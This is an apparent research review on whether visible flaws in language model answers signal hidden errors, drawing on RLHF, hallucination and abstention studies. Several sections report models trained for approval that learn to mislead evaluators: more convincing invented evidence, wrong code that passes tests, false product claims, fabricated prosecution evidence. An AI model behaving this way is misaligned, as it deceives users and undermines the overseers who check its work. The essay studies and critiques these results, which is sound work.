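The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

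| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so better answers don't explain the extra approval. The last row uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in question difficulty can't explain it either. That row is close to a hidden share for these evaluators, except that they could consult the passage or run the code.

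Many of the faults that had revealed the model's errors became rarer after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, or made up evidence unrelated to its answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF some passed all of the evaluator's tests. Wrong programs also became more tangled and harder to read, a visible fault that made their errors harder to find.

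*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the code behind these results. In the question-answering task, the software cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could not reward answers for being correct and probably rewarded arguments that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

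Wen and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that many training systems cut off long texts, and that human raters with little time can't check a long article either. But their control experiment, in which they rewarded correctness directly, supports the critics on one point. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

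RLHF therefore doesn't have to make models more persuasive instead of more accurate, as long as the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the errors in the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become harder to spot. They also retrained only the Chatbot Arena version of the question-answering model. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the prompts, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. The original figures probably overstate the effect, but nobody has shown by how much.

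*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar separation between users' reactions and the quality of advice. In the study, 200 people chose products with the help of one of two shopping chatbots, one trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings that took the outcome of the purchase into account. Both scored about 3.7 out of 5 when the conversation ended. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. Early ratings were detectably related to how well the purchases turned out only for the second chatbot. A language model, rather than people, supplied the ratings used in training, so the study doesn't show how strong the effect of real customers' ratings would be.

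In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how such training changed a chatbot's claims about products. When its data showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the chatbot described the product as having it in 12% of cases before training and 68% afterwards. When the data didn't mention the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. The association between the data and the claims, measured by Cramér's V (which extends phi to larger tables), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the chatbot could still identify which features the products had, and so that the training had mainly changed its claims to customers.

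Human feedback can also remove substantive errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which many raters would recognise.

Training for approval does not always make errors subtler. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The models were rewarded according to how much they raised a juror's belief in the defendant's guilt, with another language model playing the juror. When the juror was sceptical, invented evidence rose during training from about one claim per case to more than six. But when the researchers gave the prosecutor models the real evidence and asked whether the invented claims were true, the models accepted fewer of the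 claims from late in training than of those from the start. The juror was evidently persuaded despite the cruder inventions, so the reward put little pressure on the models to make them subtler.

Wei and colleagues also tried a penalty for eleven kinds of misconduct, which cut the number in use by more than half. Most of the reduction was in coercion, such as telling the juror "I urge you to update your belief." False and distorted evidence was harder to remove. A reader can recognise pressure from the text alone but needs the case evidence to recognise a distortion, so the remaining misconduct was probably harder to detect on average.

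### A worked example

An invented example shows how selective removal changes the measures of association. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are to easy questions and 20% are to hard ones. On easy questions, 1% of answers have a visible failure and 2% contain a silent error. On hard questions, the figures are 30% and 40%. Visible failures and silent errors are independent within each group, so any association in the pooled data must come from difficulty.

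Visible failures then become rarer in one of two ways. In Case A, they become ten times rarer on both easy and hard questions. In Case B, training cuts them to 0.5% on easy questions and 2% on hard ones. Silent errors don't change in either case, so 9.6% of all answers still contain one.

| | At first | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a visible failure | 6.8% | 0.68% | 0.8% |
| Visibly faulty answers that contain a silent error | 36% | 36% | 21% |
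| Other answers that contain a silent error | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Lift | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Phi | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

At first, 88% of visibly faulty answers are to hard questions. The same is true in Case A, so a visible failure is still equally strong evidence of a silent error, but there are far fewer visible failures. In 10,000 answers, checking every visibly faulty one would at first find 242 of the 960 answers with silent errors, but only 24 in Case A. In Case B, half of the visible failures are on easy questions, so each one is also weaker evidence of a silent error. Checking them all would find 17.

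Phi combines these two changes:

phi = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × √[*v*(1 − *v*) / (*s*(1 − *s*))]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the silent error rates with and without a visible failure, *v* is the share of answers with a visible failure, and *s* is the share with a silent error. In Case A, the difference between the error rates falls only from 0.28 to 0.26, but the square root falls from 0.85 to 0.28. In Case B, the square root is 0.30, close to Case A's 0.28, and the difference between the error rates falls to 0.11.

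A falling correlation can therefore mean that visible failures have become rarer, that they have become less informative, or both. To distinguish these explanations, a study needs to report how common visible failures are and how often answers are wrong with and without them. A developer who tracked only visible failures would see them fall by about 90% in both cases, even though silent errors had not fallen.

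## Do visible faults mark the answers and the models that are wrong more often?

Some surface signs are more common in wrong answers, such as unusual length and, in some models, a warning that something is wrong with the question. But most of the evidence comes from tests that mix easy and hard questions, so a sign may only show that the question was hard. There is much less evidence that models with fewer obvious blunders also make fewer factual errors.

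### Length

Reasoning models write out their working, sometimes many thousands of tokens of it, before they give a final answer. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran small open models on six sets of maths problems and compared the lengths of right and wrong answers. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, especially those over 10,000 tokens. The pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate larger models' worked solutions.

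The token limit explains part of this. Most of the models had to stop at about 32,000 tokens, and answers close to that limit were almost always wrong because the model had run out of room. A reader can see that such an answer breaks off, so the failure to finish the task is itself visible. Among the answers that finished, longer ones were also wrong more often, and there the reader may see nothing odd except the length. The study shows this with histograms and doesn't give error rates, so the lift and the hidden share remain unknown.

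Difficulty probably explains much of the rest. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 85% of the problems right in the general MATH500 set but only 29% in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Suppose all its AIME answers were long and all its MATH500 answers were short. Long answers would then be wrong 71% of the time and short ones 15%, a lift of 4.7, even if length didn't predict errors within either set. Real answers don't divide so neatly, but pooling six sets of such different difficulty is bound to produce some of this effect.

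Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest using length to identify failed attempts when a model answers the same question several times. Their data pool answers to different questions, so they can't show whether length distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. Su and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same question and found that accuracy usually rose with length and then fell. This supports distrusting the longest attempt, but not picking the shortest.

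Shortening the answers doesn't make them more accurate either. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested L1-Max, a version of the same small model trained to write less. It scored 84.7% on MATH500 and 27.7% on AIME, compared with 84.9% and 28.7% for the original. Both differences are well within the variation between repeated runs. The training removed some of the length that might have warned a reader but left the error rate about the same.

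### Hedges and warnings

A model sometimes points out a flaw in a question and then answers it anyway. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, measured how often this happens. They gave five models 2,511 solvable word problems and 2,600 that have no answer. In one of the unanswerable problems, Faye places crayons in 16 rows "with -6 crayons" in each, and the question is how many crayons Faye has. The right response is to say that the question can't be answered, but every model answered more than half of the unanswerable problems.

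Many of those wrong answers to unanswerable problems came with a warning. The share without one ranged from 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58% for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. These figures are rough, because the simple program that sorted the answers was only 75% accurate.

Whether a warning is a bad sign depends on which answers are compared. Among answers to unanswerable problems alone, a warning is a good sign, because a right answer must say that the problem can't be answered, which counts as a warning. Every answer without a warning is therefore wrong, while Claude's answers with one are wrong 49% of the time.

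The result reverses if the solvable problems are included. Lachenmaier and colleagues did not measure warnings on solvable problems, but if there were none, Claude's responses with a warning are still wrong 49% of the time, while those without one are now wrong only 17% of the time, because most of them are correct answers to solvable problems. The lift is 2.9. The warning mainly indicates that the problem was unanswerable. The last two columns below repeat this calculation for each model.

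| Model | Solvable problems right | Unanswerable problems right | Wrong answers to unanswerable problems that include a warning | Lift, unanswerable problems | Lift, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 70% | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 60% | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled) | 95% | 18% | 53% | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 47% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
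| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 42% | 0.3 | 1.3 |

A warning from Claude is therefore a fairly good reason to check an answer, while one from Phi-4 or Mistral adds little. Checking only the answers with warnings would miss about a third of Claude's wrong answers and about 60% of those from Phi-4 and Mistral. Needless warnings would reduce the lifts in the last column. If Claude had put a warning on a tenth of the solvable problems, its lift would fall to 2.4. Needless warnings would do more harm in ordinary use, where presumably far fewer than half of the questions are unanswerable.

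### Format, contradictions and references

Broken formatting often coincides with wrong answers because of how researchers mark the answers. Lachenmaier and colleagues told models to put the final answer in a box, and their program marked only what was in the box. An empty box for a solvable problem counted as wrong even if the working had reached the right number. Hochlehnert and colleagues warn that strict marking can also make a model seem to improve when only its formatting has changed. They recommend software that recognises the same answer in different notations.

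Testing whether sloppy formatting predicts wrong content therefore requires grading the content separately. The distinction between format and content matters less to an overseer whose software needs a particular format, as in the pizza-ordering experiment.

An answer that genuinely contradicts itself must contain an error. If it gives the paracetamol limit as eight tablets in one paragraph and twelve in the next, a reader can tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing the limit. There is therefore no need to measure how often genuine contradictions signal errors. A more useful question is whether the other claims in a self-contradictory answer are wrong more often. Crowd workers can't settle this unaided, since those in Hosking and colleagues' study reported extra contradictions in answers that were merely off-topic.

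An invented reference looks exactly like a real one, so it is a silent error until somebody searches for the article, which takes no expert knowledge. If the search fails, the claim the reference was meant to support loses that evidence but may still be true. An overseer who wants to use invented references as a sign of other errors first has to look up a sample of the model's references.

Users can treat illegible reasoning or switches between languages as a warning only if they see the reasoning, and many see just the final answer. These faults, like length, may also show only that the problem was hard.

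### Fluency and factual mistakes in the CAP dataset

*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few datasets that label clumsy language and wrong content separately for the same answers. It covers nine languages. Ten annotators wrote 900 questions about prize-winning research papers on language technology. Sixteen open models answered them from each paper's title, its authors' names and, in some cases, the start of its abstract. The annotator who wrote each question then labelled its answers for factual mistakes and fluency.

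The labels for each answer are public, so anyone can count the answers in each of the four groups of a two-by-two table. The paper shows those groups only in a chart, but totals from a related paper limit what the counts can be. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to build software that detects the two kinds of mistake. For comparison, it gives the score of a hypothetical detector that marks every answer as mistaken.

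That score is enough to work out how many answers contain a mistake. F1 combines precision and recall, and the contest used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for mistaken answers and for the rest. If a share *p* of the answers contain a mistake, the imaginary detector gets 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for the mistaken answers and 0 for the rest, so its macro-F1 is *p*/(1 + *p*). For factual mistakes in English it scored 0.467, so 210 of the 240 test answers had one. For fluency mistakes it scored 0.155, so 44 of the 240 had one.

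Even if all 44 clumsy answers were also factually wrong, 166 of the 210 wrong answers (79%) would have no fluency mistake. At the other extreme, only 30 answers were factually right, so at least 14 of the clumsy ones must have been wrong, which puts the upper limit at 93%. The same calculation for the other languages gives these ranges:

| Language | Factual mistakes | Fluency mistakes | Factually wrong answers with no fluency mistake |
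|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 18% | 79–93% |
| Spanish | 67% | 15% | 78–100% |
| French | 84% | 59% | 29–49% |
| Hindi | 91% | 23% | 75–85% |
| Italian | 33% | 15% | 54–100% |
| Bengali | 98% | 66% | 33–35% |
| Gujarati | 51% | 81% | 0–37% |
| Malayalam | 56% | 44% | 21–100% |
| Telugu | 53% | 83% | 0–32% |

The last column may overstate the hidden share, because an answer in good prose can have other visible faults, such as a contradiction. Still, in English, Spanish and Hindi, a reader judging by fluency alone would have had no warning of at least three-quarters of the wrong answers.

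The totals also limit the lift. In English it can't exceed 1.2, because even if every clumsy answer were wrong, 85% of the fluent ones would be too. In Bengali it must lie between 0.97 and 1.05. The models were wrong so often that clumsy language could hardly make an answer less trustworthy. Italian would provide a better test, since only a third of the answers were factually wrong. The Italian totals allow any lift from 0 to 4.7, so finding the actual lift requires a count of the individual labels.

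Such a count would need to allow for the type of question. A language model sorted CAP's questions into types. The share of hallucinations, which the paper defines as fluent but false answers, was 35% for questions that ask whether something is true and 76% for questions that ask for a quantity. A model can often guess "yes" or "no" correctly but is much less likely to guess the right number. How often other researchers had cited a paper made no detectable difference.

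The same person judged fluency and facts, so a halo effect could also make the association look stronger than it is. The fluency labels may also depend on taste. In English, the best software in the contest scored 0.92 at detecting factual mistakes but only 0.70 at detecting fluency mistakes, although fluency mistakes should in principle be easier for a reader to spot.

*SHROOM-CAP* reports that, in languages with plenty of training text, contestants' software that scored well at detecting factual mistakes also tended to score well at detecting fluency mistakes. The paper describes this as close alignment between factuality and fluency, but the scores don't show whether fluent answers are more often true. One team made 1,514 of the 1,571 submissions, so the pattern may largely reflect that team's methods.

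### Do models with fewer blunders make fewer factual errors?

CAP used different models for most languages, so it also allows a crude comparison between groups of models. Fluency mistakes were far more common in the Gujarati answers than in the Hindi ones (81% against 23%), but factual mistakes were far less common (51% against 91%). Across all nine languages, the two rates are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). This comparison is weak evidence, because the questions and annotators also differed and one person labelled all the Gujarati answers.

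Lachenmaier and colleagues gave their five models the same problems, so the comparison is fairer. Mistakes in simple sums are almost obvious, at least to a reader who does the sum. Mistral made the most, getting 15% of the solvable problems wrong compared with 2% to 5% for the others, but it handled the unanswerable problems about as well as Claude and GPT-4o did. DeepSeek got 95% of the simple sums right but did by far the worst on the unanswerable problems. The correlation between the two sets of results is 0.04, but with only five models, the true correlation could easily be much higher or lower.

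A model that rarely blunders on easy questions may still often get obscure ones wrong. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several benchmarks. Median accuracy was 94% on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 49% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 3% on SimpleQA (little-known facts). These medians show how much harder some questions are than others, but not whether the models that were best at arithmetic were also best at facts.

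The SimpleQA figure also treats a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance alike, as most benchmarks do. An invented example with 1,000 factual questions shows why this matters here:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50% | 90% |
| Model B | 400 | 150 | 450 | 40% | 25% |

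Model A is more accurate than Model B, but it gives three times as many false answers. It also has fewer visible failures, because an unhelpful "I don't know" is easy to notice and Model B gives nine times as many. So of these two models, the one with fewer visible failures makes more silent errors. Reporting only accuracy would hide this, so a study of visible failures and factual errors across models needs to give the percentage of each.

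Small differences between models may also be noise. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by more than three percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on small tests like this varied by 5 to 15 points when they reran the same test with a different random seed. A comparison of two models' blunders on a few dozen easy questions is likely to be similarly noisy.

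### The blunders that remain in the best models

The best current models still make some mistakes that look absurd to people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One task is to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions, so the test measures consistency as well as accuracy.

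The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and related versions, they succeeded on 86% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

Some drop is inevitable when several answers must all be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, four in a row would all be right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61%. The lower figure is therefore not evidence of a further weakness that single tries miss, but it is a better guide for anyone who plans to run the same simple task many times and can't check each result.

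These figures also don't show how often people will see such blunders in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues chose only starting prompts that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would be shocking. Choosing prompts this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the failure rate higher than it would be on a random sample of easy questions. It may also favour newer models that don't share the weaknesses of those five.

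Many of these blunders are obvious only to someone who can see the picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. If a model's answer is five when only four mugs have no steam, anyone looking at the picture can see the mistake, but the error is silent for a person who reads only the number or a program that passes it on to a stock-control system.

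Language models' blunders on text-only questions have become harder to find. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, reports an average of 83.7% for nine people without specialist knowledge and 81.9% for Claude Fable. Its makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they have tested.

A single blunder may also reflect the wording of a question more than the model's ability. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* worded each question in several ways. Of the arithmetic problems that the median model failed in their original wording, it solved 64% in at least one other wording. It also failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had originally solved. An overseer who sees one absurd mistake should therefore try rewording the question a few times before deciding that the model can't do the task.

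Models differ widely in how consistently they solve simple tasks. Across twelve representative models in Kelly and colleagues' study, the share of groups that a model got right consistently ranged from 19% to 92%. When one success in repeated tries was enough, all twelve scored at least 98.5%. Running the same models on a factuality test that counts wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether the more consistent models also make fewer silent errors.

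Other visual tests would be less suitable for this, because models tend to fail on the same items. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 461 of the 2,876 items in each of three runs, including 62% of the counting items. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), when at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A mistake that every model makes can't help anyone choose between them. Counting is especially uninformative. Accuracy on it in *HumanSightBench* stayed between 5% and 28% even as overall accuracy rose, so a strong model judged by its counting may look hardly better than a weak one.

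## Does the link weaken as models become more capable?

Incoherent and off-topic text has become much rarer since 2019. This doesn't by itself show that the remaining errors are harder to see, or that surface faults are now a weaker predictor of errors in the rest of an answer. Those two claims need different evidence.

A *changed mix* means that some kinds of failure have fallen faster than others. A *larger hidden share* means that silent errors make up more of all substantive errors. A *weaker correlation* means that a visible failure raises the chance of a silent error less than it did, so the lift or phi falls. Suppose a developer stopped a model from ever replying off topic and changed nothing else. The mix would change, and the hidden share would rise because off-topic replies are visible substantive errors. But the correlation might not weaken, since a garbled sentence could still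 be as good a sign of a false claim as before.

Most of the published evidence concerns the mix. Some of it can be used to estimate the hidden share, but very little addresses the correlation between visible failures and silent errors.

### Statistical and neural translation

Machine translation went through this change early, when neural systems replaced statistical ones. A statistical system builds a translation from short phrases in its training data and has to cover every part of the source sentence. A neural system is more like a language model that writes in the target language with the source as a guide, and it doesn't have to cover the whole source.

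In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained one system of each kind on German medical texts with English translations. They tested both systems on medical text and on four unfamiliar kinds of text: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. The main author judged 100 sentences of each kind without knowing which system had translated them. He rated fluency from the English alone and adequacy with the German beside it.

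The neural and statistical translation systems both did well on medical text. On unfamiliar text, 35% of the neural translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4% of the statistical ones. This difference did not show up in BLEU, an automatic score based on overlap with a human translation. The two systems averaged 11.7 and 11.8 on unfamiliar text.

The paper also reports that 84% of the neural translations and 57% of the statistical ones were inadequate. If these figures cover the same sentences, the hidden share was about 42% for the neural system (35 out of 84) and 7% for the statistical one (4 out of 57). But the paper's next sentence refers to "these two test sets", so the 84% and 57% may describe only two of the four unfamiliar kinds of text. Even then, the hidden share would be at least 38% for the neural system and at most 14% for the statistical one.

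These shares apply to a reader who sees one sentence at a time. In one example, the German for "But be subtle about it" came out as a sentence about pharmacokinetics in patients with kidney problems. The sentence is fluent, but anyone who came across it in the middle of a film would know it was wrong. The definition also includes translations that were only partly fluent, which are visibly flawed. For someone watching the whole film, the neural system's hidden share would be well below 42%.

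The paper does not calculate the correlation, but its figures limit how strong it could be if they cover the same sentences. In that case, the neural system's lift was at most about 1.5, because so many of its fluent translations were also inadequate. The statistical system's lift could have been as high as 12. The exact values depend on how many of the acceptable translations were not fluent, which the paper doesn't report. If half were not fluent in each system, the lifts would be 1.1 for the neural system and 4.5 for the statistical one.

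This comparison shows a larger hidden share and probably a weaker correlation. But it compares two methods of translation, not a weaker and a stronger version of one method. The neural system was also failing badly on text unlike its training data. When Müller and colleagues trained a neural system on all five kinds of text, it averaged 35.4 BLEU on the four kinds the first system had not been trained on, up from 11.7. They did not count fluent but inadequate translations for the new system, so the effect of better training on the hidden share is unknown.

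### Marked errors from GPT-2 to GPT-3

The pattern is less consistent within a single line of language models. The readers in the study by Dou and colleagues marked more than 41,000 passages. The researchers compared the share of text that each kind of error covered in paragraphs that GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 generated with the same sampling settings.

Incoherence, breaches of common sense and "encyclopedic" errors (false statements that the reader recognised) all became less common as the models grew. The rates of off-topic passages, grammatical mistakes and bad arithmetic stopped falling between GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion). Self-contradiction was least common in the smallest model, GPT-2 Small, and rose with model size before falling. Dou and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Small was too incoherent to make a clear point and then reverse it, which is another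 example of the masking effect.

Recognisable factual errors fell as models grew, while off-topic passages levelled off. This does not fit the idea that scale removes only the faults readers can see on the surface, because grammar and relevance should then have improved most and factual errors least. Some of the trends depend on the measure. When the researchers counted marked passages instead of measuring their length, grammatical mistakes kept falling up to GPT-3. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as smaller models but at greater length, restating one idea for several sentences where GPT-2 Small might write that dogs are "starting to start".

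Sampling settings can also change the mix of errors. More random sampling made GPT-3 go off topic more and repeat itself less, so the plateau in off-topic text might look different at another setting.

The study can't show whether a larger share of errors went unnoticed, because it counts only errors that readers found. A fall in encyclopedic errors could mean that GPT-3 got more facts right, or that it made false claims about subjects the readers knew less about. A single reader also evidently misses many errors that a panel of ten can find. One reader typically marked 35% of the text that the other nine had marked as redundant, 9% of the self-contradictory text and 3% of the text with encyclopedic errors, though some of the other readers' marks were mistaken.

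The readers also raised more false alarms on better text. One of the researchers rechecked 160 marks and estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's best text were justified, compared with 9% of those on newspaper articles. Dou and colleagues conclude that errors are harder to spot in better writing. This may be true, but the check didn't measure missed errors, because it covered only passages that readers had marked. The check does suggest that real visible errors fell faster than the raw counts, if false alarms were rarer on the weaker models' text.

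### From no answer to a wrong answer

A model can also fail visibly by not answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tracked this kind of failure across 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, *Nature*, 2024). The models did sums, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and carried out practical tasks such as reformatting data. A program sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, evasions and text that was not an answer.

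Later models gave more correct answers, but they also gave more incorrect ones, because avoidance fell so far. In GPT-4 it almost disappeared. The researchers measure the change with the ratio

*i* / (*a* + *i*)

where *i* is the number of incorrect responses and *a* the number of avoidant ones. This is close to the hidden share if a non-answer counts as a task not done, and it rose with scale. It is an upper limit, since a reader can see that some wrong answers are wrong. Anyone can check the sum 3,913 + 92, which is one of the paper's examples of an easy question that a capable model got wrong.

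Model size and instruction training both contributed. Among models that had only learned to predict text, the larger ones gave considerably more wrong answers. Models further trained to follow instructions avoided questions much less than those without that training. The models without it often continued the text with something irrelevant, so much of their avoidance was not caution. Instruction training replaced some of these responses with statements that the model didn't know, which Zhou and colleagues regard as an improvement, but such statements were too rare to prevent the overall drop in avoidance.

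In a separate survey, the researchers asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' outputs were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, including on questions they could recognise as difficult. Their checking was dependable only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. The published results plot these mistakes against the difficulty of the question, not the capability of the model. They therefore support the view that many wrong answers are silent for ordinary users, but they don't show that wrong answers from better models are harder to catch.

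More capable models still fail on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Readers can often recognise mistakes on easy questions, so at least some visible failures remained while errors on harder questions became less common.

The study also offers indirect evidence that the correlation between avoidance and wrong answers may have strengthened in later GPT models. If difficulty causes both, avoidance should be more common on hard questions, but mostly it was not. Avoidance correlated weakly with difficulty only in some LLaMA models and the last three GPT models, on anagrams, cities and science. So in the GPT family, avoidance became rarer but may have become a slightly better sign that a question was hard.

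Zhou and colleagues' main data end with GPT-4 in 2023 and exclude models that reason at length or use tools. They later published dozens of examples of similar mistakes by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but selected examples can't show how common those mistakes were.

How often a model avoids answering also depends on how developers configure it. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes a rule that replaces an answer with "I don't know" when the estimated confidence falls below a threshold such as 80%. Raising the threshold turns some silent errors into visible non-answers but also discards some correct answers. A developer can therefore raise or lower the share of failures that are silent without changing how capable the model is.

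### The hidden share in models of 2025 and 2026

Newer tests confirm that capability alone does not determine the hidden share. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asked models 6,000 specialist questions and gave them no access to search or other tools. They told each model to answer only if it was confident, and another model graded the answers as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their "hallucination rate" is incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct. This is the same ratio that Zhou and colleagues used, except for the partly correct answers.

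Artificial Analysis (2026) later applied the test to two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The accuracy and hallucination rates below are published figures, and the two middle columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
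| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Across the models in the original study, general capability did not reliably predict either knowledge or the hallucination rate. On this test, GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly than Haiku, but it also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Grok 4 answered as many correctly as GPT-5 and gave fewer wrong answers. Fable 5 answered many more correctly than either GPT-5 or Grok 4, and its hallucination rate was similar to Grok 4's.

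Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy rose by about two points, and so did the share of questions answered wrongly. The newer model abstained less often, so a larger share of its failures was hidden. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 also abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

Other developers have moved in the opposite direction. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test from autumn 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones), at 54. That score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which implies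 that it answered 22% incorrectly.

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are both among the strongest models on the test. Excluding non-answers and partly correct answers, about a quarter of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Gemini's. An overseer who counted non-answers as a bad sign would prefer Fable because it gives far fewer of them, even though it makes several times as many silent errors.

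These low rates come from a test in which models are told to decline when unsure, an instruction ordinary users rarely give. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), five models ranging from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 were asked factual questions directly. They answered every question, never admitting ignorance, and each got between 39% and 41% wrong. Oddly, GPT-5.5 did no better than Llama 3 8B, a much older and smaller model. Some of the questions may be ambiguous or have outdated reference answers, in which case the true error rates were lower.

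Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer does not always help either. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in arithmetic, medicine and science, and told them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 83% for a penalty of 5 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models hardly ever abstained at any penalty, and as the penalty rose their scores soon fell below zero, which is what they would have earned by never answering.

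The subject of the questions also matters. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured how often models declined questions they should have declined, across 20 datasets. Results ranged from almost never to nearly always, and no model did best on every dataset. A 4% hallucination rate on one test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

A model can also make few silent errors even when a large share of its failures are hidden. On questions about Islamic law in *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were wrong less than 15% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-120B were wrong 38% to 43% of the time. All the models tried to answer nearly every question, so few of their failures were visible refusals. Someone who needs legal advice is still much better off with one of the first three models. For most purposes, the number of silent errors per hundred answers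 matters more than the hidden share, which can rise just because visible failures have become rarer.

### New replies to old prompts

The tests above use short questions with known answers, but Potts and Sudhof studied real conversations. They also make the most direct claim that failures stay invisible as models improve. Automatic annotators found some kind of failure in 62,557 of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users reacted to the failure in 12% of these, didn't react in 79%, and reacted to some failures but not others in the remaining 9%.

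About 63% of the conversations had only one user message. Without a second message, the user can't complain about the reply, so any failure in it counts as invisible, however obvious it was. Among conversations with several user messages, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%.

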